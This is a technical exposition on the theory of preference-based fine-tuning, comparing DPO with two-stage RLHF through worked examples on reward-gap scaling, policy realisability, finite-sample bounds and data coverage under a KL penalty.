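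If A nearly always beats D, the learner can prefer A without knowing the size of the reward gap. It needs to estimate large gaps when it must choose between two good responses that the data mostly compare with a bad one. Suppose π_ref gives D 98% of the time and A and B 1% each, with rewards of 0 for D, 10 for A and 9 for B. Among 10,000 comparisons, about 196 pair A with D and another 196 pair B with D. D has a 97% chance of losing all of these, in which case only the two or so direct comparisons of A and B can show which is better. If D's reward were 8, A would win about 173 of its 196 comparisons with D and B about 143, which would make the ranking of A and B fairly clear.

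More data would eventually settle the first case through direct comparisons of A and B. Fifty of these are enough to rank A above B almost certainly, but they make up only one comparison in 5,000, so the dataset would need about 250,000 comparisons. That number doesn't increase if A and B both move further above D. In this example, then, the learner can avoid needing exponentially more data as rewards grow, but it still needs a dataset large enough to include enough of these rare pairs. Choosing which pairs to compare can reduce the amount of data needed, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends pairs that are fairly close in reward for this reason.

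Online collection can find such pairs during training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* to obtain a bound polynomial in R_max, answering an open question from Xie and others. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, compares responses from the current policy with responses from a fixed sampler, which is initially π_ref. It trains the policy to beat the sampler as often as the best policy would, then makes the trained policy the new sampler. While the sampler is far from optimal, each replacement raises its reward by at least a constant amount, so about R_max replacements are enough. Once a response's reward exceeds that of the sampler's response by at most 1, its shortfall in reward is at most 20·R_max times its shortfall in win probability, so the bound avoids exponential dependence on R_max.

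The resulting number of comparisons is of order d·R_max^7·log(|R|/δ)/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where |R| is the size of the reward class. The main theorem assumes that choice probabilities are linear in d known features, and an appendix extends it to more general classes. At R_max = 10, R_max^7 is 10 million and e^(2R_max) is 485 million. At R_max = 5, the polynomial factor is larger, at 78,125 against 22,026. In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where a preference model supplied the judgements, SE-POPO reached a win rate of 73.3% on held-out prompts after three rounds, against 72.4% for repeated DPO. Such a small difference is weak evidence of how much the exponential matters in practice.

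None of this applies to a fixed dataset, where the learner cannot replace the sampler. No published theorem appears to give polynomial dependence on R_max from fixed choices alone, although a less visible result may exist. Related work on bandits suggests that proofs could at least rely less on the worst slope. *Generalized Linear Bandits* (2025) uses the fact that, for yes-or-no outcomes, the slope changes by at most a factor of e when the gap changes by 1. This property has greatly reduced the dependence on the inverse slope in bandit research, but those results are for learners that choose their own actions.

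Some lower bounds contain a different exponential term, in 1/β. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes bounds of this kind that arise when the reference policy almost never produces the best response. Choosing pairs with similar rewards would not help in that case, because the learner is unlikely to see the best response even once.

For fixed data, recording how long people take to choose can remove the exponential dependence on R_max. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, show that for linear rewards it reduces the growth of the error from exponential to polynomial in the size of the rewards. The decision model used in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows why. Evidence drifts towards one of two thresholds at a speed equal to the reward difference,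 with random noise added, and the person chooses when it reaches either threshold. This gives Bradley–Terry choice probabilities and makes decisions faster when the reward difference is larger. In the model's units, the average decision takes 0.099 at a difference of 5 and 0.050 at a difference of 10, so decision times differ twofold between cases that are hard to tell apart from choices alone. The method needs response times in the dataset and a decision model that fits the raters. For long responses, reading time could easily hide the difference in decision time.

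## What if the model class cannot express the optimal policy?

DPO can recover π* only if the policy class Π contains π*, an assumption called policy realisability. For a language model, Π is the set of policies its weights can produce. If π* lies outside Π, the policy DPO learns depends on which pairs of responses people compared, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not correct this.

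### Why nobody can check it directly

The optimal policy depends on the true reward, which nobody observes. Even if the reward were known, checking whether the model class can express the optimal policy would mean searching for a setting of billions of weights that gives every possible response the right probability.

The training loss is only indirect evidence of whether the class can express the optimal policy. If people prefer C to B 73.1% of the time, no policy can bring the average loss on that pair below 0.58. An observed loss of 0.65 could mean that the class is too small or that the judgements are noisier than expected. Telling these apart requires repeated judgements of the same pair, and preference datasets often have only one per pair. If a larger model reaches a lower loss on held-out comparisons, the smaller one failed to capture some pattern in the preferences. If the larger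 model does no better, the smaller one may still be inadequate.

A counting argument suggests that exact realisability is unlikely. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, treat the true reward as a list of m numbers, one for each prompt and response. Policies with d parameters can encode only a d-dimensional surface of such lists, and d is far smaller than m, so almost every list lies off the surface. But real rewards are not arbitrary and may share structure with the network, so we can't infer the size of the mismatch from this argument.

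*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* gives a reason why the policy class is harder to get right than the reward class. A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy must choose each token based on what is likely to follow. Suppose a correct answer has reward 1 and a wrong one 0, and π_ref finishes correctly 90% of the time after one opening token and 10% of the time after another. At β = 1, π* raises the log-odds of the first opening over the second by 0.78. To match this, the policy has to encode how often π_ref succeeds after each opening, whereas a reward model only has to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

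### Two prompts that share one parameter

Suppose there are two prompts, each with responses A and B, and π_ref gives each response probability 1/2. A's reward is 5 higher than B's on prompt 1 and 2 lower on prompt 2. Prompt 1 has probability 1/3, and β = 1. The optimal policy gives A with probability 0.993 on prompt 1 and 0.119 on prompt 2. But the model class has only one parameter, p, which is the probability of A on both prompts.

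The best policy in this class depends on A's average advantage, which is 5/3 − 4/3 = 1/3, so p = σ(1/3) ≈ 0.583. DPO instead averages A's win rates. Since π_ref is uniform, the policy implies that A beats B with probability p on either prompt, and the loss is smallest when p equals the overall fraction of comparisons that A wins. A wins 99.3% of them on prompt 1 and 11.9% on prompt 2. The table gives DPO's solution with unlimited data.

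| Comparisons from prompt 1 | DPO's p | Change in expected reward from π_ref | Regularised gap to the best policy in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.207 | −0.098 | 0.295 |
| 33% | 0.411 | −0.030 | 0.060 |
| 50% | 0.556 | +0.019 | 0.001 |
| 90% | 0.906 | +0.135 | 0.260 |

In the second row, the comparisons match the true mix of prompts, but DPO still moves in the wrong direction. π_ref itself has a gap of only 0.014. DPO errs because the logistic function gives the large advantage on prompt 1 too little weight. An advantage of 5 raises A's win rate 49 points above one half, while a disadvantage of 2 lowers it 38 points below.

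Two-stage RLHF avoids DPO's error if its reward model can score the two prompts separately. The reward model then learns reward differences of 5 and −2 from any mix of comparisons. The second stage optimises the shared parameter over the true mix of prompts and returns 0.583 in every row. If the reward model also had to use one difference for both prompts, two-stage RLHF would make the same error as DPO.

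### DPO as a projection, and a proposed repair

Gopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, DPO with unlimited Bradley–Terry data selects the implicit reward in its class whose choice probabilities are closest in KL divergence to the true ones. The divergence weights each pair by how often people compared it. If the class contains the true reward, the divergence is zero and the weights don't matter. Otherwise, changing the weights generally changes which reward DPO selects.

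The paper's example has one prompt, three responses with rewards 1, 2 and 0, and a uniform π_ref. The policies are proportional to (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1), so raising the first response's probability lowers the second's. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO fits their reward difference of 1 and not the other differences. At β = 1, the resulting policy is (0.665, 0.090, 0.245). The probability of the best response falls from 1/3 to 0.090, and the expected reward falls from 1 to 0.85. The paper's theory relies on a linear approximation that is accurate for large β, but the implicit reward differences in this example are exactly linear in θ, so the failure occurs at every β.

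This example depends on an unbalanced dataset. A uniform π_ref would generate all three pairs equally often, and DPO would then raise the expected reward to about 1.17. The two-prompt example shows that matching the data to π_ref and the prompt distribution does not always solve the problem.

When β is large, two-stage RLHF moves the policy only a short distance from π_ref, and many different rewards produce the same move. The proposed repair, AuxDPO, builds on this behaviour. In the three-response example, adding the same amount to the first two rewards makes no difference, because the class can make one of those responses more likely only by making the other less likely. The true reward (1, 2, 0) is therefore equivalent to (−1/2, 1/2, 0), which a policy in the class can encode.

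AuxDPO adds a trainable offset to the implicit reward of each response in the data. A penalty keeps the offsets close to those that would leave the RLHF solution unchanged. The offsets can then account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a large enough β, AuxDPO recovers, up to a small error, the policy that two-stage RLHF would find with the true reward.

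Training Llama 3.1 8B on the UltraFeedback preference dataset raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions across many subjects, from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. With training on part of MMLU-Pro itself, accuracy reached 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

The theorem doesn't readily explain these gains. With a finite dataset, the penalty pushes the sum of the responses' log-probability gradients, weighted by the offsets, towards zero. As the paper notes, models usually have far more parameters than the dataset has responses, so the gradients are probably linearly independent. In that case, the sum is exactly zero only if every offset is zero, and AuxDPO with an exact constraint would be plain DPO. Any benefit would then have to come from offsets that violate the condition, which the theorem does not cover.

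### Which class is too small?

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* compares the two methods with unlimited data and exact optimisation, scoring policies by J_β with the true reward.

| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains π\*** | Both methods reach π* | DPO reaches π*; two-stage RLHF can fall short |
| **Policy class does not** | Two-stage RLHF finds the best policy in the class; DPO can miss it | Either can win; they tie if the classes match |

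In one of its counterexamples, DPO stays at the reference policy for every β. Two responses have reward 1 and a third has reward 0. The reference policy is uniform, and the policy class forces the third response's log-probability to be the average of the other two. Lowering the third response's probability therefore requires favouring one of the good responses over the other. People are indifferent between those two, so DPO leaves all three probabilities at 1/3. At β = 0.1, the uniform policy scores about 0.67 on the regularised objective. Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward finds a policy that nearly always gives one of the good responses, which scores about 0.89.

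The reverse case places the same restriction on the reward model instead of the policy. The reward model then rates all three responses equally, so two-stage RLHF returns π_ref, while DPO with an unrestricted policy finds π*.

The paper also tests these predictions on GPT-2 Large, using another model's scores as the true reward. Two-stage RLHF did better when half of the policy's layers were frozen, and DPO did better when the reward model was restricted. The DPO runs sampled new responses during training, so they are only indirect evidence about the offline method.

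In practice, the reward model is often smaller than the policy. InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. A small network may be enough to express a simple reward, so the size difference alone doesn't place InstructGPT in the right-hand column of the table.

### Error rates with finite data

In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) compare how the two methods' errors shrink with more data. They assume Bradley–Terry preferences, finitely many prompts and responses, and rewards between 0 and 1. The reward is linear, r(x, y) = ω·φ(x, y), where φ lists d_R known features of the prompt and response and ω is a vector of weights to learn. Policies are log-linear, meaning π(y|x) is proportional to e^(θ·ψ(x, y)), with d_P known features ψ and weights θ. The reward class contains the true reward, and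 the policy class contains π_ref. The policy features can also express every linear reward, which makes π* log-linear.

Let π_opt be the policy with the highest expected reward when no penalty applies. With exact optimisation, the bounds on the plain gap are, up to constants and logarithms,

two-stage RLHF: β·KL(π_opt‖π_ref) + √(d_R/n),

DPO: β·KL(π_opt‖π_ref) + d_P/(βn).

The first term arises because training optimises a penalised objective while performance is measured by unpenalised reward. The second is the statistical error. These summary forms omit a coverage factor from each statistical term. This factor is large if the compared responses hardly differ along some direction of feature space. The summary of the two-stage term also omits the inverse slope of the logistic function, which grows exponentially with the largest allowed length of ω.

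The 1/β factor in DPO's bound comes from converting rewards to probabilities. If the implicit reward differences are wrong by about e, the log-probabilities are wrong by about e/β. For small errors, the KL divergence from π* is then about e²/(2β²), so the regularised gap, β·KL(π̂‖π*), is about e²/(2β). Since e² is of order d_P/n, the gap is of order d_P/(βn).

For fixed β, and ignoring the omitted factors, DPO has the smaller statistical term when

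n > d_P²/(β²·d_R).

With 1,000 reward features and 1,000 policy features, this threshold is 1,000 comparisons at β = 1 and 100,000 at β = 0.1. With 100 reward features and 10,000 policy features, it is 100 million at β = 0.1. Two-stage RLHF therefore has the smaller bound when data are scarce, β is small, or the reward needs far fewer features than the policy.

Nika and colleagues also consider choosing β to suit the data. One term in DPO's bound grows with β and the other shrinks. Writing K for KL(π_opt‖π_ref), the best choice is β = √(d_P/(nK)), which gives a bound of 2√(K·d_P/n). The two-stage bound has no 1/β term, so β = 0 minimises it and leaves √(d_R/n). Both bounds then shrink like 1/√n, and the main remaining difference is between d_P and d_R. Setting β to zero relies entirely on the learned reward, which is safe here only if the data cover every feature direction well.

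A smaller bound does not always mean a better method. If both methods use the same features and the limits on ω and θ do not bind, they return the same policy, so the smaller bound applies to both. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* likewise finds no difference in sample complexity in this setting. The comparison shows that the method with the simpler class to search has the advantage.

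That paper constructs a case where the reward is simpler than the policy, although both models have d features. Responses have two tokens, and the first token's contribution to the reward depends on only k of its d features. DPO's policy must also account for which second token π_ref is likely to generate, and this can involve all d features. The mean squared error in the learned reward differences is then of order k·log(d)/n for a reward model and at least of order d/n for DPO. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, these expressions are about 69/n and 1,000/n.

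The advantage depends on an estimator that searches for the best k features, and this search is generally too slow for large d. The faster estimator in the paper only guarantees an error of √(k·log(d)/n). The lower bound for DPO requires n to be at least of order d², and at that size the faster estimator's guarantee is weaker than DPO's d/n. The theorem therefore shows that the preference data contain enough information for a reward model to do better, but not that a fast algorithm can use it.

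### When optimisation stops early

The bounds so far assume that training finds the exact optimum. Nika and colleagues add terms for stopping after t steps:

two-stage RLHF: (1 − 1/n)^t + e^(−t)/β,

DPO: (1/β)·(1 − β/n)^t.

The two-stage method's first term comes from fitting the reward and its second from optimising the policy. Both methods converge exponentially in t, but the rates are slow when n is large. With 33,000 comparisons, reducing the reward-fitting term by a factor of 100 takes about 152,000 steps, and reducing DPO's term by the same factor at β = 0.1 takes about 1.5 million. These are upper bounds for particular step sizes, so they do not predict actual training times.

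The proof for the policy stage also makes an assumption that rules out most language models. It requires the feature vectors of all possible responses to the prompts in the data to be linearly independent, so the policy must have at least as many features as there are prompt–response pairs, which is enough to set every response's probability separately. Nika and colleagues argue that one can always construct suitable features, but with 10^470 possible responses no model could store them.

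### When the reward lies outside the class

Suppose no linear reward equals the true one, and the closest differs from it by at most ε_app for any prompt and response. Nika and colleagues show that the two-stage bound then grows by 2ε_app, which more data does not reduce. For DPO, the extra term is the smaller of 2ε_app and a constant times β·KL(π_θ*‖π*), where π_θ* is the best log-linear policy. They suggest setting β proportional to 1/√n, so that DPO's extra term vanishes as the sample size n grows.

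This works only if the KL divergence stays bounded as β shrinks, which is a strong condition. In the two-prompt example, π* approaches always giving A on prompt 1 and always giving B on prompt 2, while the best policy in the class approaches always giving A. In the limit, that policy earns 2 units less reward than π* on two thirds of prompts, so β·KL(π_θ*‖π*) tends to 4/3 instead of zero. If the policy class does contain π*, the extra term is zero at any β, and DPO has the advantage shown in the top right of the table above.

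### The target and the curvature of the loss

Whether a class is large enough also depends on the loss. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, study a family of methods that train on

z = log(π(a|x)/μ(a|x)) − log(π(b|x)/μ(b|x)),

where μ is a chosen base policy. DPO uses μ = π_ref and the logistic loss, −log σ(βz), when people prefer a. A variant called IPO uses the squared loss, (βz − 1)².

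Each loss has its own target. For the logistic loss with μ = π_ref, the target is π*, as in the derivation of DPO. If μ gives every response the same weight, the target is proportional to e^(r/β) and does not depend on the reference policy. In the earlier example with π_ref = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), rewards (0, 1, 2) and β = 1, equal weights change the target from (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) to (0.090, 0.245, 0.665).

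If people prefer a with probability η, the expected squared loss is smallest when βz = 2η − 1. Agarwal and colleagues assume that one policy in the class meets this target for every pair. Under Bradley–Terry, this assumption can fail even if the class contains every policy. For example, if A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2, the target is 0.462 for both B over A and C over B. Any policy that meets both targets has a value of 0.924 for C over A, but the target there is 0.762. Minimising the squared loss then gives a compromise that depends on how often people compared each pair. A policy can meet every target if win probabilities are linear in reward differences, which Agarwal and colleagues concede is less realistic.

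Their main theorem bounds KL(π_target‖π̂), the divergence between the target policy and the trained one. The bound grows with a coverage constant and with how far the training loss is above its minimum, and it shrinks as the loss becomes more curved there. If the loss is nearly flat around its minimum, a policy can be far from the target and still have nearly minimal loss. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, while the logistic loss flattens exponentially as βz grows, for the same reason that large reward gaps are hard to estimate.

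To test this, Agarwal and colleagues trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and used Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare its summaries with those of the initial model. Quality improved at a similar rate under both losses at first, but with the logistic loss it peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while with the squared loss it stayed stable. Under the squared loss, π_ref was consistently a better base policy than a uniform one. The table gives their estimates from the end of training, with curvature measured with respect to βz.

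| Loss | Base policy | Average z | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | π_ref | 73.2 | 0.00066 |
| Logistic | Uniform | 72.9 | 0.00068 |
| Squared | π_ref | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Squared | Uniform | 4.9 | 2.0 |

These numbers fit the theory but don't isolate curvature as the cause. The logistic loss has low curvature at the end because z has already grown to 73. On a pair that people judged only once, the logistic loss keeps falling as z grows, whereas the squared loss reaches its minimum at a finite z. Stopping the logistic runs at 2,000 steps would also have avoided the collapse. The experiment covers one task and one small model, so it supports the squared loss as the more stable choice for long training but provides little evidence about which loss gives the better policy when training stops at the right time.

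## Is the KL penalty enough when the data miss some responses?

If rewards are bounded and the model class is large enough, a reward learned from enough comparisons is accurate on pairs of responses from π_ref. But the trained policy may favour responses that the data hardly cover. The KL penalty discourages this too weakly to rule out large losses.

### Carrying the error to another policy

For two responses a and b to the same prompt, let e be the absolute error in the learned reward difference between them. Let ε² be the average of e² over pairs from π_ref. To find the error under another policy π, draw a from π and b from π_ref. Then

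E[e, with a from π] = E[(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x))·e, with a from π_ref] ≤ √(C^π)·ε.

The equality reweights each response by the ratio of its probability under π to its probability under π_ref. The inequality follows from Cauchy–Schwarz, which gives an upper bound of ε times the square root of the average squared ratio under π_ref. This average squared ratio equals the average ratio under π, which is the coverage coefficient C^π.

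This change of measure can be nearly exact. Suppose π_ref gives one response with probability 1/1000, and the learned reward overrates that response by 1 but is right on all others. Then ε is 0.045. For a policy that always gives this response, the bound is √1000 × 0.045 ≈ 1.41, and the actual error is 0.999.

A guarantee compares two policies, so it needs this step twice. Let π_c be the comparison policy and π̂ the trained one, which maximises the penalised objective with the learned reward. On that objective π̂ scores at least as well as π_c. Switching to the true reward changes the two scores only by the reward errors, because the penalties stay the same. This gives

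plain gap ≤ (√(C^(π_c)) + √(C^π̂))·ε + β·KL(π_c‖π_ref) − β·KL(π̂‖π_ref).

The argument applies to DPO because its policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. If ε = 0.01, a comparison policy with coverage 2 contributes 0.014 to the bound, while a trained policy with coverage 1000 contributes 0.32.

The analyst can choose a comparison policy that the data cover well, but the trained policy π̂ depends on the data. Without more information about π̂, the proof must allow for the worst coverage coefficient in the policy class, which is the all-policy requirement. Huang and colleagues say that the dependence on this coefficient is tight for methods like DPO.

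Song and colleagues prove a similar bound for DPO's regularised gap, using the largest ratio instead of the average. They reweight both responses in each pair at once, so their bound multiplies ε by C. At C = 1000, reweighting one response at a time would multiply ε by only about 63.

### What the penalty still allows

The term −β·KL(π̂‖π_ref) is the penalty's contribution to the bound. It would remove the trained policy's coverage if it grew as quickly as √(C^π̂), but it grows much more slowly. For a policy that always gives one response, the KL divergence is only log C. (A chi-squared penalty grows in proportion to C, so it can keep up.)

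Even with the KL penalty, the optimal policy π* can make a response far more likely than the reference policy π_ref does. The ratio π*/π_ref is e^(r/β)/Z, where Z is the normalising constant. With rewards between 0 and R_max, Z is at least 1, so the ratio can approach e^(R_max/β), which is about 4.9 × 10^8 at R_max = 1 and β = 0.05.

Suppose β = 0.05, one response has reward 1 and all others have reward 0, and π_ref gives the rewarded response once in 4.9 × 10^8 samples. The optimal policy gives this response half the time, and its coverage coefficient is about 1.2 × 10^8. A policy class that satisfies realisability must contain this policy. If the learned reward wrongly assigns 1 to a response that rare, training shifts the policy towards a worthless response by the same amount.

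Even when the KL divergence is small, the ratio between a policy's probability for a response and π_ref's can be large. A policy can give 10% of its probability to a response that π_ref gives once in 220,000 samples, a ratio of about 22,000, while its KL divergence from π_ref is only 0.9. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.045. If the learned reward overrates the response by 1, the apparent gain is 0.1, which exceeds the penalty.

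### Four responses and 100 comparisons

Huang and colleagues construct an example with one prompt and four responses. The reference probabilities depend on the number of comparisons, n. The reward class contains only two rewards, the true one and one that swaps the values of two rare responses. The table shows the case n = 100 and the policy DPO returns at β = 0.1 if it selects the wrong reward.

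| Response | π_ref | True reward | Wrong reward | DPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.401 |
| Good | 0.005 | 1 | 0 | 0.00003 |
| Bad | 0.005 | 0 | 1 | 0.596 |
| Common but worthless | 0.490 | 0 | 0 | 0.003 |

The dataset contains 200 sampled responses, and the chance that none of them is the good or the bad one is 0.99^200, or about 13%. Both rewards then fit the data equally well, so maximum likelihood may return either. (The paper's proof counts n responses instead of 2n, but its stated lower bound of 0.06 on this probability still holds for every n from 2 upwards.)

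The failure can also occur without a tie. If the only informative comparison is between the good response and the safe one, the good response loses 38% of the time, and maximum likelihood then selects the wrong reward.

DPO's policy weights each response by its reference probability times e^(r̂/β). The weights are 0.5·e^5 ≈ 74.2 for the safe response, 0.005·e^10 ≈ 110.1 for the bad one, and 0.495 for the other two together. Dividing by the total of 184.8 gives the last column. The policy's true expected reward is 0.201, which is 0.299 less than always giving the safe response. The expected reward of π_ref is 0.255, so training has made the policy worse.

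The learned reward looks accurate under π_ref, with ε about 0.14. The safe policy's coverage coefficient is 2, but the trained policy's is about 71. The change of measure therefore allows an error of up to 1.19 under the trained policy, and the learned reward overstates that policy's value by 0.60. Two-stage RLHF with the same reward class would return the same policy.

Changing β trades one kind of loss for another.

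| β | Safe | Bad | Common but worthless | Loss against always safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.000 | 0.498 |
| 0.1 | 0.401 | 0.596 | 0.003 | 0.299 |
| 0.2 | 0.831 | 0.101 | 0.067 | 0.084 |
| 0.5 | 0.719 | 0.020 | 0.259 | 0.138 |
| 1 | 0.618 | 0.010 | 0.368 | 0.187 |

When β is small, the policy exploits the wrong reward. When β is large, it stays so close to π_ref that it keeps giving the worthless response. The safe and bad responses are equally likely at β = 1/(2 log n), which is 0.109 here. (The formula for this loss in the paper's main text has e^(1/2) where the algebra gives e^(1/(2β)), and the figures above use the corrected form.)

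### Ruling out every β

On this prompt alone, a well-chosen β works. The loss is smallest, at about 0.082, when β is near 0.22. For large n, setting β = 1/log n makes the loss about 1/√n, the usual statistical rate. Huang and colleagues need a second prompt to show that no β is good enough.

Their Proposition A.1 covers a variant of DPO with an added supervised-learning term, which reduces to plain DPO when that term has zero weight. Half of the time, the prompt is the one above. The other half of the time, it is a second prompt, where the safe response has a small reward, ζ = log 2/(2 log n), and the other responses have reward 0. Because this reward is so small, the policy strongly favours the safe response only when β is small. For β of at least 1/(2 log n), the odds of the safe response are at most e^(ζ/β) ≤ 2, so the policy gives it at most two thirds of the time.

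With probability at least 0.06, the loss against always giving the safe response is then

- at least 1/16 if β ≤ 1/(2 log n),
- at least log 2/(16 log n) if β ≥ 1/(2 log n).

The comparison policy's coverage coefficient is 2, so a method that needed only single-policy coverage would have a loss of order 1/√n. Huang and colleagues' chi-squared method achieves this rate on the same problem. With a million comparisons and β = 1/log n ≈ 0.072, DPO's average loss is about 0.0057. Nearly all of that loss comes from the added prompt, and halving that part while keeping β = 1/log n takes about 10^12 comparisons.

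As the dataset size n grows, the construction makes the rare responses rarer and ζ smaller. On a fixed problem, more data would eventually include the good and bad responses, and DPO would learn which is which. The proposition rules out a general guarantee for DPO based on single-policy coverage alone, at any failure probability below 6%. It doesn't show how often such failures occur in practice.

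### Global and local coverage

Song and colleagues ask whether sampling from the policy during training reduces the coverage requirement. Their global condition requires all-policy coverage, measured by the largest ratio. Their local condition requires this coverage only for policies within a chosen KL divergence of π_ref.

An example with three responses shows that DPO needs global coverage. Both π_ref and the optimal policy π* give only the first two responses. Suppose another policy multiplies π*'s probabilities for those two by e^(−s/β), where s is a small error in their implicit rewards, and gives the remaining probability to the third response. At β = 0.1 and s = 0.01, the third response gets 9.5%.

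This policy's implicit reward is wrong by only 0.01 on each response in the data. The difference between its implicit rewards for the first two responses is exactly right, so it has the same DPO loss as π*. But its KL divergence from π_ref is infinite, and its regularised objective value is minus infinity.

Song and colleagues show that DPO's loss permits this policy, but they don't show that training would find it. The infinite score also depends on π_ref giving the third response zero probability, but a language model gives almost every response some probability. If the three rewards were equal and π_ref gave the third response with probability one in a billion, the regularised gap would be about 0.17.

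The analysis of two-stage RLHF assumes that the reward model's outputs lie between −R′ and R′. The trained policy's KL divergence from π_ref is then at most 2R′/β, so the data only need to cover policies within that divergence of π_ref. The bound on the trained policy's regularised gap has the same form as DPO's, with the local coverage constant in place of the global one.

This separation depends largely on bounded rewards. When rewards are bounded, the trained policy's ratio to π_ref is at most e^(2R′/β) whatever the data, which is finite but can be enormous. DPO would have a similar limit, e^(V_max/β), if its implicit rewards were bounded, but bounding them is harder than bounding a reward model's outputs.

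Local coverage also gives no advantage in the four-response example. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the local condition covers all policies within a KL divergence of 20. The largest possible divergence in the example is log 200 ≈ 5.3, so the local and global conditions are the same. Two-stage RLHF fails on this problem despite bounded rewards and an exact KL penalty, which supports Song and colleagues' conjecture that single-policy coverage is not enough for KL-regularised RLHF.

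"The Importance of Online Data: Understanding Preference Fine-tuning via Coverage" also proposes HyPO, a hybrid method that adds a KL penalty to DPO and estimates it on responses sampled from the current policy. These responses need no preference labels. The paper tests HyPO by training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, repeating each run with three random seeds, and using GPT-4 to judge the summaries.

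| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

These results are consistent with the idea that DPO's loss controls the policy poorly outside the data. But HyPO still performed worse than PPO, and Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may also generalise better.

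### When seen responses inform unseen ones

In the four-response example, DPO lowers the probability of every response in the dataset. The safe response falls from 0.50 to 0.40 and the worthless one from 0.49 to 0.003. The bad response, which is not in the dataset, gains most of the probability. Researchers have often observed DPO lowering the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses in practice.

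The same pattern can also be a good sign. Suppose three responses have features (1, 0), (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1), rewards are linear in these features with weights (1, 10), and the data contain only the first two. Their rewards are 1 and 5.5. Because the second response lies halfway between the other two, its advantage of 4.5 over the first implies that the third is better again by 4.5. With a uniform π_ref and β = 1, DPO with enough data gives the unseen third response 99% of the time, and that response is the best one. (This example is from Song and colleagues, whose proof has the weights in the opposite order, which would make the unseen response the worst.)

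A coverage coefficient based on response probabilities is infinite here. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* instead uses a coefficient based on features. It is the smallest C such that, in every direction of feature space, the variance under the target policy is at most C times that under the policy that generated the data. If the data contain the first two responses equally often, this coefficient is at most 4 for every policy over the three responses.

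Feature coverage helps only if the features describe rewards correctly. In a simulation by Song and colleagues with 500 unrelated responses, half of them missing from the data, DPO raised the average probability of the missing ones even though the data contained no evidence of whether they were good. The four-response example fails for a related reason. Its class of two rewards links responses in a way that can't be checked against the data, so an arbitrary choice between the rewards also fixes the values of the unseen responses.

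### What no offline method can avoid

The bound on the plain gap depends on how well the data cover both the comparison policy and the trained policy. The dependence on the trained policy comes from the method, and pessimistic methods are designed to remove it. Some dependence on how well the data cover the target is unavoidable.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* proves a lower bound on the error of any method that learns from a fixed set of n comparisons. In its construction, the target policy is nearly uniform over d responses, but the policy that generated the data rarely gives any response but one. For every method, there is a target for which the expected KL divergence from the target to the trained policy is at least of order C/n or 1/d², whichever is smaller. Here C is the largest feature coverage coefficient over data policies within a chosen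 distance of the target.

Collecting new judgements during training avoids the slow rate. The paper analyses a version of DPO that repeatedly samples from the current policy, obtains preferences on the new responses and retrains. Once a batch is larger than about C, the next policy is closer to the target and its samples cover the target better. Reaching an error ε in the policy's parameters takes on the order of C·log(1/ε) comparisons in total, whereas offline training needs at least on the order of C/ε². With C = 1000 and ε = 0.01, these are about 4,600 and 10 million comparisons, ignoring constant factors.

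*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning? (2025)* proves that online methods also need to sample a number of responses that grows with the coverage coefficient of the optimal regularised policy, unless they take time exponential in the number of features. In the paper's hard case, one rare response reveals which parameters are good. The learner can either sample from π_ref until this response appears or search the parameter space by brute force.

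### Long responses

The probability ratio of a whole response is the product of its tokens' ratios. If every token independently had a coverage coefficient of 1.05, a 100-token response would have a coefficient of 1.05^100 ≈ 130, and a 1,000-token response would have one of about 1.5 × 10^21.

A model's measured KL divergence gives a lower bound on its coverage coefficient, C^π ≥ e^(KL(π‖π_ref)), because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. In the summarisation experiments, DPO's divergence of 44.9 for the smaller model implies a coverage coefficient of at least 3 × 10^19, and HyPO's divergence of 27.1 implies at least 6 × 10^11, even though the responses had at most 53 tokens. The preference dataset had about 93,000 training comparisons, so guarantees that use this coefficient for the trained policy are vacuous for both methods. Any success must depend on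 generalisation between responses, which ratios of whole-response probabilities do not capture.

A few responses with huge ratios can also dominate the average. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a coverage profile instead. Adapted to this setting, Cov_N(π) is the probability that a response from π has a ratio π/π_ref of at least N. Applying the change of measure only to responses below this threshold gives

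average error under π ≤ √N·ε + 2R_max·Cov_N(π),

if the learned rewards also lie between 0 and R_max. Suppose a policy gives 10% of its responses a million times as often as π_ref does, and its other responses about as often as π_ref. Its coverage coefficient is about 100,000. With ε = 0.01 and R_max = 1, the original bound is 3.2, which is larger than any possible error. Setting N = 10 gives 0.03 + 0.2 = 0.23.

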